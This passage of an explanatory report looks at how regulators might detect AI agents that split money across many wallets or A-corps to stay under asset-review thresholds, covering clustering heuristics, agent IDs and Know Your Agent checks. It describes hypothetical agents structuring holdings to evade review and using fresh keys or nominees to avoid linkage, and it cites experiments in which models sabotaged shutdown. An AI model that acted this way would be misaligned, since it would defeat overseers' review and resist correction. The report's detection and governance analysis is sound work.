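Congress responded within months by giving the offence its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reports and split the money to avoid them. They no longer have to prove that he knew this was a crime, so Ratzlaf would probably lose today on the same facts.

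A principal whose agent splits money on its own initiative would have a much better defence. Agents rarely handle cash, so this example uses a hypothetical future law that makes it an offence to divide an agent's holdings to evade a $10,000 review. The owner of an online shop gives an agent $40,000 to run it. The agent opens five wallets, puts $8,000 in each and writes in its reasoning log that smaller wallets will avoid a review. The owner has never heard of the review or the wallets.

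Neither she nor the agent's developer had the purpose of evading anything. If a person had written the agent's log, it would be strong evidence against that person. But the cash regulations, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*, define a "person" as an individual, a corporation, a partnership or another entity with legal personality. An AI agent is none of these, unless someone has built a legal entity around it. If the new law used the same definition, nobody in this example would have committed the offence.

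A prosecutor might argue that the agent was acting as the shop's employee. US companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, if the employees meant at least partly to benefit the company. But in those cases the court attributes a human employee's intent to the company, and here no human had the required intent. No published decision appears to settle whether an agent's reasoning could substitute for it.

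Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can also treat a defendant as knowing something if she thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. This might apply if the owner saw five similar wallets on her screen and turned off the notifications. The doctrine would help to prove what she knew, but the prosecutor would still have to show that she wanted to evade the review.

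The case is much easier if the owner gave the order. If she tells her agent to keep every wallet below $10,000 so that nobody looks at them, she herself has the purpose of avoiding a review, and her written instructions may prove it. If she discovers the wallets later and leaves them as they are to avoid a review, she arguably forms that purpose then.

The duty to report suspicious transactions may not depend on anyone's guilt in the same way. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it suspects that they are "designed to evade" the reporting rules, and it doesn't have to work out who could be convicted. A wallet provider with a similar duty could report the shop's five wallets even if no court could punish anyone for them.

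The rules for foreign accounts and large shareholdings largely avoid the problem, because the holder has to disclose the total regardless of why it was divided. People who fail to report foreign accounts can face a civil penalty even if the failure was not deliberate. A similar duty would make the shop owner responsible for reporting the whole $40,000 and give her a reason to track what her agent opens. It could also penalise her for wallets she had little chance of finding, since even OpenAI took three months to notice the one its model had used.

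## Tracing separate wallets and accounts to one controller

Disclosure rules rely on the holder to report the total. If nobody has declared that 101 wallets have the same controller, a reviewer has to infer it from evidence such as a joint payment, a common funder or a shared computing bill.

The reviewer can justify a review by linking only some of an agent's wallets. If each holds about $9,901, linking any two brings the known total to about $19,802, well over the $10,000 threshold. An agent with 1,000 wallets of $1,000 each would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to link ten of them.

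### Addresses that pay together

The best-studied method comes from Bitcoin. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) explains that each Bitcoin transaction uses up amounts left by earlier transactions and creates new amounts. Suppose someone has received 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.4 at address B, and wants to spend 0.6. Their wallet can combine both amounts in one transaction. Doing so normally requires the keys to both addresses, so an observer can infer that one person controls A and B.

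Investigators call this rule of thumb the common-input or multi-input heuristic. It is the most prominent way of grouping Bitcoin addresses, according to Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*. An investigator would apply it to an asset review as follows:

1. Put each address in a group, or cluster, of its own.
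2. Find a transaction that spends from A and B, and merge their clusters.
3. Find another that spends from B and C. The cluster now contains A, B and C, even though A and C have never paid together.
4. Repeat this for every transaction, then add up the balances in each cluster.

If the agent bought $200,000 of computing equipment with one Bitcoin transaction from 21 addresses, the investigator would link all 21 at once. This method would link none of them if each address paid the seller separately.

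The method also goes wrong when several people combine their payments in one transaction for privacy. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) explains that the algorithm then merges all the paying addresses, along with every cluster they already belonged to. If ten strangers with 50 addresses each do this once, their addresses become a single cluster of 500. If each person has $2,000, the cluster holds $20,000, and ten people well below the threshold look like one person above it.

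Schnoering and colleagues try to find such mistakes with a neural network. The network gives each address a set of numbers that reflects its place among the payments, and it is trained to give similar numbers to addresses in the same cluster. The researchers then rebuild each cluster by joining the most similar addresses first. If the last step joins two very different groups, the original cluster may have combined two users, and an investigator can split it into those groups.

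This works well in theory if each user's addresses resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's, but the researchers stress that their proofs don't guarantee anything about real Bitcoin data. The network also learns from clusters that the old heuristics produced, and someone has to decide how different two groups must be before a merge is treated as suspicious.

Another way to extend a cluster is to look for change. If 0.7 bitcoin goes into a transaction and the seller receives 0.6, most of the rest usually returns to the buyer at a new address. It can be hard to tell the change from the payment. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested various rules on transactions where the change was already known. One rule treats the rounder amount as the payment. In its loosest version, it identified the change correctly in 46.7% of cases and wrongly in 1.2%. A rule based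 on finding later transactions with the same number of outputs was right in 28.3% of cases and wrong in 12.9%.

Most of this helps little with agents that use stablecoins. These tokens circulate mainly on blockchains such as Ethereum, where an ordinary payment comes from a single address, so there are no joint payments to find.

### Shared keys, funders and destinations

A repeated public key is the strongest evidence on any blockchain that addresses share a controller. *Quality over Quantity* describes KeyLinker, a method that looks for the same public key behind different formats of Bitcoin address. KeyLinker produces no false merges, because the match is mathematical. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) extends the idea to keys that people use on more than one blockchain, so a reviewer could count someone's bitcoin and ether together.

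However, an agent can easily use a different key for each wallet. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) explains that most wallet software can generate many keys from one secret phrase of 12 or 24 words. Outsiders cannot work back from the addresses to the phrase. All 101 wallets could therefore come from one phrase, and the ledger would not show it. But an investigator who found the phrase on a seized computer could regenerate every key.

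New wallets also need money, and a shared source may connect them. *LOCARD* (2026), a study of AI agents for blockchain investigations, examined transfers linked to the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. It found groups of addresses whose money came from the same earlier addresses, up to three transfers back, and it describes this as only part of the laundering network. Tracing money further back finds more links, but also more coincidental ones. If each address has ten funders, its money could come from up to 1,000 addresses three transfers back, and some of those may belong to exchanges that fund thousands of unrelated people.

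Transaction fees are a related clue. On Ethereum, the sender pays fees in ether, so a wallet that holds only stablecoins usually needs some ether before it can spend them. If an agent sent that ether to 101 wallets from one address, the transfers would connect them all.

*A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) uses a similar clue against Railgun, a service that hides which deposit paid for which withdrawal on Ethereum. Users whose withdrawal address runs short often top it up from an older account, sometimes the one they deposited from. The researchers therefore link a deposit address to a withdrawal address if either has paid the other directly, though they acknowledge that some of these links may be false. Their only rule that cannot produce a false link is to match deposits and withdrawals made by the same address.

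Shared deposit addresses can also help link wallets to one controller. Exchanges commonly give each customer an address for paying in, so two wallets that send money to the same deposit address may well have the same owner. But the address could also belong to a seller. If 500 unrelated agents buy computing time from a seller who collects payment at an exchange, they will all send money to that seller's deposit address.

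Timing is better for supporting or ruling out a link than for establishing one. A withdrawal cannot come from a later deposit. If 101 wallets first become active within the same hour, a reviewer has reason to look for other connections. But a sudden fall in prices can prompt many unrelated agents to trade within the same minute.

### How often these methods are right

Researchers can measure the accuracy of clustering only if they know who controlled the addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* cites a 2015 study that used a flaw in a Bitcoin program to obtain the addresses of 37,585 wallets. The multi-input heuristic alone linked an average of 69.34% of a wallet's addresses. Later research attributed this success mainly to people reusing addresses or combining them unnecessarily. An agent trying to hide its holdings would probably avoid both.

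*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the heuristic on lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency firms had supplied to meet legal reporting duties. Among the listed addresses, the heuristic found 71% of the pairs that belonged to the same firm and never grouped addresses from different firms. But one large firm accounted for this result, and the test left out unlisted addresses that the heuristic had put in the firms' clusters.

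On measures covering whole clusters, precision was only 36% and recall 44%. Precision is roughly the share of what the method grouped together that belonged together, and recall is the share of what belonged together that it found. The method failed almost completely for some firms. If these rates carried over to asset reviews, a reviewer who attributed $20,000 to an agent might be right about only $7,200, which is below the threshold.

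Commercial tracing firms combine several methods with their own records of who uses which address. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the attributions of Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from three illegal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's attributions were false. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) reports that Chainalysis found 95% of Wall Street Market's sampled addresses and 79% of Hansa Market's, but only 25% of BestMixer's, a service that obscures where money came from.

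Marrinan, a compliance consultant, says the firms have a low rate of false positives because their customers include police, who have to prove their cases in court. The firms therefore aim for at least 99% accuracy and leave out links they can't support, even if this means missing many real ones.

BestMixer is the closest comparison to an agent hiding its holdings. If a reviewer found 25 of the agent's 101 wallets, those wallets would hold about $250,000, easily enough for a review. But BestMixer handled many people's money and attracted a police investigation. An agent with 101 rarely used wallets would leave fewer transactions to study, and a tracing firm might never have a reason to look for it. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time, and adding a second tracing firm showed that their results are hard to generalise.

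### Patterns of payments between accounts

A reviewer can look at the pattern of payments instead of looking for a shared key or funder. Researchers describe two patterns as typical of smurfing. In scatter-gather, one account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same destination. In gather-scatter, many accounts pay into one, which then pays many others.

Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, score each account by how closely the payments around it resemble these shapes. The basic version ignores the direction of payments. It looks at an account's neighbours, which have dealt with it directly, and at the accounts two steps away. It then calculates three densities, each of which is the share of possible connections that actually exist:

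- D1, among the accounts two steps away;
- D2, between the neighbours and the accounts two steps away;
- D3, among the neighbours.

In pure smurfing, all the intermediaries deal with the destination but not with one another, so D2 is high and the other densities are low. The score is

D2 − (w1 × D1 + w3 × D3) / (w1 + w3),

where w1 and w3 weight the two densities by the number of possible connections. It ranges from −1 to 1.

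In one of the paper's examples, an account pays three intermediaries, which all pay the same destination. D2 is 1, D3 is 0, and D1 drops out because only one account is two steps away, so the score is 1. In another example, an ordinary account has a D1 of 0.4 and a D2 and D3 of one third each. With weights of 30 and 6, its score is about −0.06.

Now suppose the agent sends $9,901 from one account to each of 101 new wallets. If the wallets all pay the same computing supplier, the original account scores 1. If each pays a different supplier, D2 falls to 1/101 and the score to about 0.01. If the wallets keep the money, no accounts are two steps away, and the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. GARG-AML therefore detects money passing through intermediaries, but an asset review also has to find money that stays in the wallets.

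Deprez and colleagues first tested the method on 66 artificial networks of about 100 to 100,000 accounts, in which they had planted smurfing patterns with two to ten intermediaries. On average, 53% of the ten highest-scoring accounts in each network were involved in laundering. This rose to 98% when a decision tree combined the scores with information about neighbouring accounts. But in the smallest networks, 40% to 74% of all accounts were part of a planted pattern, so even random choices would often have been right. When existing accounts with ordinary payments acted as intermediaries, only 3% of the basic score's top ten were involved in laundering.

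The researchers also used two larger datasets from an IBM simulator of people, companies and banks. The smaller one has 515,080 accounts and about 5 million transactions. They classed an account as a laundering account if more than a tenth of its transactions were part of laundering. The basic score ranked a random laundering account above a random other account 61% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. GraphSAGE, a neural network that also used details such as amounts and currencies, did so 97% of the time, but an investigator cannot easily see why it flags an account.

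The basic score did better on accounts used almost entirely for money laundering. It ranked them correctly 82% of the time in the smaller dataset and 91% in the larger one, though both figures are based on very few accounts. This is mildly encouraging for asset reviews, because an agent might use some wallets only for its split holdings.

Some of the method's simplifications would matter more for AI agents. The score ignores amounts and timing, so 101 payments of $9,901 count the same as 101 payments of $5. To save computing time, the researchers also tried removing the accounts with the most connections, assuming that launderers seldom use large utilities or shops. With agents, one of those accounts could belong to a cloud company that all the wallets pay, and removing it would erase the pattern.

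### What banks, exchanges, cloud hosts and model providers can see

Businesses that serve an agent may have better evidence than the ledger. A bank sees its own customers' transactions and the account numbers at the other end, but not what happens between two accounts elsewhere. According to Sarkhosh and colleagues, exchanges collect names, identity documents, network addresses, activity logs and device fingerprints (combinations of settings that help to recognise a computer). If an agent uses an exchange to move money from one blockchain to another, the exchange may have the only record that connects the two sides of the transfer.

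A cloud host rents out the computers that agents run on. It knows who pays for each machine and can see some of the network traffic, but it may not know what a program is doing. ROME's developers, for example, needed their own logs to explain the cloud firewall's alerts.

A model provider probably has more direct evidence of who controls whom than any other business, because it runs the language model and receives the text that goes into it. If a parent agent writes "keep your balance under $10,000" to 101 sub-agents, and all of them use the same provider, the provider's logs may contain the instruction 101 times, and may also show which account paid for the parent and the sub-agents.

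That evidence disappears if the agent's principal downloads a model and runs it on private computers. If the parent uses one provider and the sub-agents another, each provider has only part of the conversation. Providers may not keep every log and may be slow to search the ones they have, as OpenAI was with its model's test-token wallet.

| Business | What may link the holdings | What it usually cannot see |
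|---|---|---|
| Bank | Customer's identity, logins, payments to and from its accounts | Payments between accounts elsewhere; who instructs the customer |
| Exchange | Identity documents, devices, deposits and withdrawals | Activity at other exchanges; who instructs the customer |
| Cloud host | Who pays for the machines, when they run, some network traffic | The purpose of a program; balances elsewhere |
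| Model provider | Instructions, tool requests and the account paying for the model | Models run elsewhere; payments that never appear in the text |

### Limits on pooling records

A reviewer who could combine all four kinds of record would be much more likely to trace the holdings. But the records contain much private information. An agent's logs may include its principal's medical questions or business plans, although the agent has no privacy of its own to protect. EU data-protection law generally requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and restricts its use for new purposes.

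In the US, Section 314(b) covers information sharing between financial institutions, so it would not ordinarily let a bank exchange records with a cloud host or model provider. Banks must also keep suspicious activity reports confidential, so a bank that asked a cloud company about a customer could not mention having filed one. Investigators can obtain records through legal process, but they first need enough evidence to know whose records to request.

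Deprez and colleagues give a rough idea of what banks could gain by sharing records. In the smaller IBM dataset, which is simulated, the largest bank could see an average of 7% of the connections within two steps of its customers, while the 50 largest banks together could see 42%. The test did not show that this wider view helped banks catch more launderers. The laundering score was so unreliable for the single bank's customers that the restricted view did no measurable harm, and for the 50 banks it performed about as well on their pooled records as on the complete network. The simulation is also unrealistic, because half of its 30,528 banks have four customers or fewer.

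The researchers suggest federated learning, in which each bank trains a common model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. They note that the method would need adapting for payment networks, where a single transaction may appear in two banks' records.

Hong Kong has taken a more conventional approach. In November 2025 it set up a task force of police, customs, financial regulators and licensed cryptocurrency platforms, The Block reports. Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority said the task force had improved the quality of intelligence, but he described quickly linking wallets to real people as a key challenge. The task force, as he described it, does not include cloud hosts or model providers.

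### Agents that behave alike

KPMG's *Your money, their agent* recommends watching for an agent's "fingerprint", by which the consultancy means its credentials, tools and timing. Its warning signs include:

- one agent identity or API key (a password that software uses to reach a service) rapidly opening several accounts or wallets;
- many small transfers just under a threshold;
- money moving in circles between agents for no clear business reason;
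- bursts of tiny payments at all hours.

KPMG, a consultancy, offers these signs as advice and gives no data on how often each one is right. Some are likely to be much better than others. A shared API key is fairly direct evidence, although a company that runs agents for thousands of customers might use one key for all of them. Payments at three in the morning are unusual for a person but normal for software. KPMG also says banks should distinguish healthy automation from small-scale structuring.

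Similar behaviour is particularly misleading as a sign of common control when AI agents run the accounts. If two people both keep $9,901 in an account and pay their bills in alphabetical order, an investigator might reasonably suspect a connection. Two agents might share those habits just because they run on the same model, even if their principals have never met, in which case the habits would identify the model and not the controller.

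Suppose a reviewer is looking at 100,000 wallets, and one agent secretly controls 100 of them. Agents built on the same popular model control 20,000 of the wallets, including those 100. Even a test that recognised the model perfectly would only narrow the search to those 20,000, raising the share controlled by the agent from 0.1% to 0.5%.

The test could also miss wallets if an agent runs its sub-agents on different models, because the sub-agents' habits may then differ even though they have the same controller.

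A reviewer should compare suspicious wallets with unrelated wallets whose agents use the same model, rather than with wallets in general. If unrelated agents also tend to keep $9,901, that balance is weak evidence that the suspicious wallets have the same controller. An uncommon private instruction or a bill paid from the same account is stronger evidence, because another user of the model would be unlikely to share it.

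### Why a good test can produce mostly false flags

Suppose the reviewer has a better test for the same 100,000 wallets. It flags 90% of the agent's wallets and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 of the agent's 100 wallets and 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 8% of the flagged wallets will belong to the agent.

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites benchmarks of about two hours for an average suspicious activity case and up to 21 hours for a complex one. At two hours each, checking the 1,089 flagged wallets would take one analyst 2,178 hours, or more than a year. Authorities already struggle with the reports they receive. The paper also notes that Danish institutions filed over 80,000 in 2023, and that fewer than half received any follow-up.

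A test for links between wallets needs an even lower error rate, because there are so many pairs to check. The 100,000 wallets form about 5 billion pairs, of which only 4,950 connect two of the agent's wallets. If the test wrongly linked one in a million unrelated pairs, it would produce about 5,000 false links. Each false link could merge two clusters and add a stranger's money to the total.

The harm from a false flag depends on the response to it. A short check wastes a few hours, but freezing a wallet could stop an honest business from paying its staff. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that bad clustering can lead to false convictions.

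A second test can remove most of the false flags if it makes different mistakes. The reviewer might first look for common funders, then ask a cloud host whether one customer pays for the machines. If the second test has the same error rates as the first, about 81 of the agent's wallets and only 10 others would remain. But if both tests depend on habits that come from the model, both will flag many of the 999 innocent wallets.

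## Registering agents and deciding which of them count as one

A reviewer who wants to add up an agent's holdings has to decide what counts as one agent. The reviewer may learn from traces that eighteen agents share a computing bill, but still has to decide whether a review threshold should apply to each agent or to the whole group.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting agents with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others insist that they followed his instructions. Before anyone can work out which AI was responsible, they have to decide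 whether the original agent and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

### Five tests of sameness

The same question arises when a group like this holds money. Suppose Dana owns a furniture shop and tells an agent to buy stock for it. This parent agent starts seventeen copies of itself and hires two people. The parent, the copies and the two people each hold $9,000, so the parent directs $180,000 in total, although none of the twenty reaches the $10,000 threshold.

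The parent has the keys to its own wallet and to twelve of the copies' wallets. The other five copies have their own keys but follow the parent's instructions. The two people keep the money in their own bank accounts. Dana also uses an unrelated agent, built on another company's model, to manage $8,000 of her savings.

| Test | Whose holdings it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Same human principal | Parent, 17 copies and savings agent | $170,000 |
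| Same keys | Parent and 12 copies | $117,000 |
| Same model | Parent, 17 copies and every stranger's agent on that model | $162,000 plus the strangers' holdings |
| Same goal or coordination | Parent and 17 copies, plus the two people if following orders is enough | $162,000 or $180,000 |
| Same beneficiary | All twenty and the savings agent | $188,000 |

All five tests would trigger a review at a threshold of $10,000, but at $150,000 the key test would miss the group. The choice of test also affects which innocent agents a reviewer examines and whose money could be frozen as a result.

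The principal test is the easiest to apply, because banks and model providers usually know their customers' names. But it counts the savings agent's money, which the parent cannot touch. It would also treat a company with 5,000 agents in separate departments as one very large agent. It misses the $18,000 held by the two hired people, whose accounts are in their own names only, and it fails if nobody can find the principal.

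Shared keys are better evidence of control, but a wallet service might keep the keys for thousands of unrelated customers, and a strict key test would count them all as one. The test also misses the five copies with their own keys. The parent could lower its total further by handing more keys to its copies, and it would lose little control as long as they kept obeying.

Sharing a model is very weak evidence that two agents are under common control, since strangers' agents may run on the same model. A test based on shared models would also miss any sub-agent that its parent ran on a cheaper model. A developer might still want to know how much money all the agents on one model hold, because a single flaw in the model could put all of it at risk. But that total would not belong to any one agent.

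The goal test is harder to apply but has a better argument for it. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. When either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter her, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat them as one to deter them.

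Dana's agents could be like either pair. If they all want the shop to have stock and don't care which of them buys it, $9,000 in one wallet is as useful to them as $9,000 in another. But a copy might want to make the purchase itself, and would then compete with the others for money. Copies can also receive different instructions. In another of Arbel and colleagues' examples, two copies have to book flights for the same user, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and it is unclear whether they would cooperate or fight.

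There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The experiments were about shutdown, however, and a model might treat money differently.

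Reviewers cannot observe goals directly, and unrelated agents may share one. Two strangers' agents might both be raising money for the same flood appeal without exchanging a message. Coordination is easier to observe, and the US rule on groups of shareholders uses a similar criterion. Grouping agents by coordination also covers the two hired people, who may care only about their fee. But a shop and its suppliers coordinate every day, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the agents coordinate on how to use each other's money.

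The beneficiary test also catches hired people, because the $18,000 is meant for Dana's shop. Like the principal test, it wrongly adds her savings. It would fail worst in the case that most needs a review, where the parent has begun to pursue a goal of its own. Dana would then no longer benefit from the money, and there might be no other beneficiary to name.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents into two parts. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to the human responsible for them. Thick identity separates one AI actor from another by sorting copies, models and sub-agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Dana's parent agent and her savings agent share a thin identity but have different thick identities.

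They argue that thin identity is not enough to govern agents. The responsible person may be dead, bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful one cannot watch every decision. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart, but not the employee, if a Walmart employee murdered people. If AI agents pursue goals and adjust to costs, then taking an agent's assets should affect its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.

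An asset review needs both kinds of identity. The reviewer has to find Dana to ask what the money is for. But if the threshold is meant to limit the harm one bad goal could do, the total should cover everything that agents with that goal can spend, which depends on thick identity.

Arbel and colleagues concede that thick identity is difficult to establish. Agents running on different companies' models can work closely together. An agent may also change gradually, through new instructions, memories and versions of its model, until nothing of the original is left. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Their proposal therefore doesn't require anyone to inspect an AI's goals.

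### Agent IDs

Labeling agents before they start moving money could reduce the guesswork. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would contain a unique string and other information, such as safety documents, past incidents or the company running the system. Existing user accounts don't distinguish between two agents that work for the same user, and API tokens usually can't identify the same agent at a different service.

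An instance is a very small unit for an asset review. By this definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. Dana's group would have eighteen IDs, and a threshold applied to each ID separately would miss the group entirely.

The 2024 paper's partial remedy is to let an instance's ID link to its "ancestor", the instance that created it. A reviewer who followed all seventeen links to Dana's parent agent would find $162,000. If the copies made their own copies, the reviewer could follow those links too.

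The two hired people have no ancestor, so their $18,000 would still be missing from the total. If a wallet outlasts the session that opened it, the reviewer needs a record of which instance took it over. Somebody also has to record the ancestor. If the parent starts a copy through a different company, that company may not know about the parent. Dana may issue the IDs herself if she runs the copies on her own computers.

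Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on IDs: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Encryption and digital signatures can help against these, but they cannot reveal a missing ancestor, because a signature shows who issued an ID and not whether the issuer left something out.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds identity binding. Someone checks the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions, as a vehicle registry links a licence plate to a driver. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it only for a purpose such as legal action.

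With identity binding, a reviewer could trace all eighteen agents to Dana even if the ancestor links were missing. But this would bring back the weakness of the principal test, because her savings agent would also carry her name. The 2025 paper also points out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so they wouldn't help a bank that can't read them.

### Know Your Agent checks

Banks carry out "know your customer" checks to establish who a customer is. "Know Your Agent" applies the same idea to software agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists it among the ways to keep someone accountable when agents make payments. According to the paper, market participants need to know who authorised an agent's action, what limits applied to it, and how to reconstruct it afterwards.

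All of Dana's copies could pass such a check honestly. Each would name Dana as its principal and show that it may spend up to $9,000. Unless the bank combined the results, it would approve eighteen small agents that could together spend $162,000. To add up holdings, the bank would also have to use the Know Your Agent check to ask which other agents have the same principal or parent, and what they hold. It could compare the answers with its own records, but would need information from other firms to find holdings elsewhere.

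Banks are currently putting more effort into deciding who is liable. Under JPMorgan Chase's new digital services agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to The National Law Review. This contract creates a kind of thin identity that makes Dana responsible for her agents' instructions without the bank having to know whether she has one agent or eighteen.

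### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. None exists yet, though Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software partly governs.

**Human owner.** Whoever forms an A-corp must disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is recorded. The owners normally risk only what they have invested, as in an ordinary company, but courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for leaving the company with too little money.

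The owner gives an AI manager a secret cryptographic key, called the master key, which the manager can use to spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts or settle lawsuits. The law treats anything signed with the key as the A-corp's own act.

The manager can issue tokens that let other AIs do only certain things. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A seller could check a token against a public registry almost instantly.

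Every action carries a signature, which creates an audit trail. After something goes wrong, investigators can trace the signature to a token, the token to the master key, and the key to the A-corp and its owner.

If Dana's parent agent managed an A-corp, it could give each copy a token worth $9,000. The A-corp would own the $162,000, so the reviewer could see the total without deciding whether the copies were one agent. The savings agent could work through a separate A-corp, which would keep its holdings out of that total. The $18,000 held by the hired people would still be in their names, although the audit trail would show the payments to them.

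Thin identity comes directly from the registered owner. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop because agents need resources. A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose the A-corp's money and has no legal way to recover it, so sensible managers will share those powers only with AIs whose goals they trust. Careless A-corps will run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like one agent with coherent goals.

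Nobody has been able to test that prediction, because the market it describes does not exist. The argument also has a gap when applied to asset reviews. Even if every A-corp comes to have a single set of goals, agents who share those goals may still run several A-corps. Anna and Betty could run one each. If they don't care which of them succeeds, they should count as one agent, but the registry would list two.

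### Whether agents would multiply A-corps

Arbel and colleagues address a similar worry in a footnote. They expect that agents will not form an A-corp for every copy, because each A-corp would need registration and capital, and having many would hinder internal operations. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

The AT&T comparison is weak here because AT&T would gain nothing from those subsidiaries, whereas an agent could use extra A-corps to avoid review if the threshold applied to each one separately. In the earlier example of an agent with $1,000,000, a review had an expected cost of $50,000, and splitting cost $10,000 in weaker control. To stay below a $10,000 threshold, the agent would need 101 A-corps instead of one. Leaving aside the risk of detection, the extra 100 would be worth forming if each cost less than $400.

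A government could charge more than $400, but honest owners would have to pay the fee too, and even $400 would be 5% of the money Dana's savings agent manages. Registration fees also deter splitting less when the threshold is higher. At a $100,000 threshold, the agent splitting its holdings needs only eleven A-corps, so the fee would have to be about $4,000 to have the same effect.

A capital requirement, like the wallet deposits discussed earlier, would cost the agent little if its A-corps could still spend the money. If each A-corp had to keep $5,000 untouched, the agent would have $505,000 sitting idle across its 101 A-corps. That would seriously hinder most plans, but small honest businesses would also each have $5,000 they couldn't use.

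The argument about internal operations is stronger for people than for software, which can manage many accounts with little extra effort. Arbel and colleagues themselves warn elsewhere that AIs may hide who acted by multiplying entities, as people do when they form subsidiaries of subsidiaries. They are probably right that there would be far fewer A-corps than copies, since copying an AI is much easier than registering a company, but an agent needs only 101 A-corps to avoid this threshold.

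People have formed extra companies when the law rewarded it, though companies also form subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, such as operating abroad or separating a risky business from a safe one. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly owned shares in ten taxi companies. Each had only two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab, which limited how much an injured person could claim from any one company. New York's highest court held that the complaint did not justify making him personally liable.

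US tax law offers an even closer parallel because it involved a threshold. In 1965, companies paid 22% tax on their first $25,000 of profit and 48% on the rest. Owners could divide a business among several companies and claim the lower rate for each. Each extra company could save them up to $5,000 a year, even after a penalty tax Congress had introduced to discourage such splitting. In 1969 Congress voted to phase out the advantage by making companies under common control share one allowance of profit taxed at the lower rate.

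Arbel and colleagues' reply therefore fails if the threshold applies to each A-corp. But their registry would make it easy to apply the threshold to each owner instead. If Dana owned 101 A-corps, a reviewer could find them all under her name and add up their assets. The total would again include her savings, but the reviewer could check the audit trails to see whether the same AI manager controlled all the A-corps.

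To avoid this, the agent would have to find other people to own the A-corps. Limited liability might make them easier to recruit, since they would risk little of their own money. But Arbel and colleagues note that an owner may take an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down. A nominee who owns an A-corp could therefore have a legal right to take its $9,901, though he might be stealing if he took money he was holding for the agent in his own bank account.

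Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be quick to look behind A-corps that someone has used to escape liability. That could help a person who has already been harmed, but it would help less with an asset review, which has to identify the group before there is anything to sue over.

### Agents that never register

An agent that wants to avoid a review could refuse to register. Arbel and colleagues think many sellers would prefer registered agents, because a seller can sue an A-corp that doesn't pay. They call an agent without an A-corp "unbanked" and expect it to have trouble buying the computing power it needs to run. But a seller who is paid in advance in stablecoins has little reason to worry about unpaid bills.

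Arbel and colleagues accept that the market will not make registration work on its own. A person hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials, some sellers will want anonymity, and others will prefer not to ask for credentials. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance and health care.

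Chan and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They suggested that services handling financial transactions could limit how often agents without IDs may use them, but said that these agents should still have access. Such limits would inconvenience a small developer less than a ban, but would do little to stop an agent that makes only one large payment a month.

Requiring sellers to refuse unregistered agents could help even if some sellers ignored the rule, because those sellers might charge unregistered agents more. The agent with $1,000,000 expects a review to cost it $50,000. If it plans to spend all its money, avoiding the review is no longer worthwhile once those sellers charge about 5.3% extra. An agent that expects to lose everything in a review would pay far more, so a modest markup would not deter the agents with the most to hide.

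### The banks' blocks of October 2026

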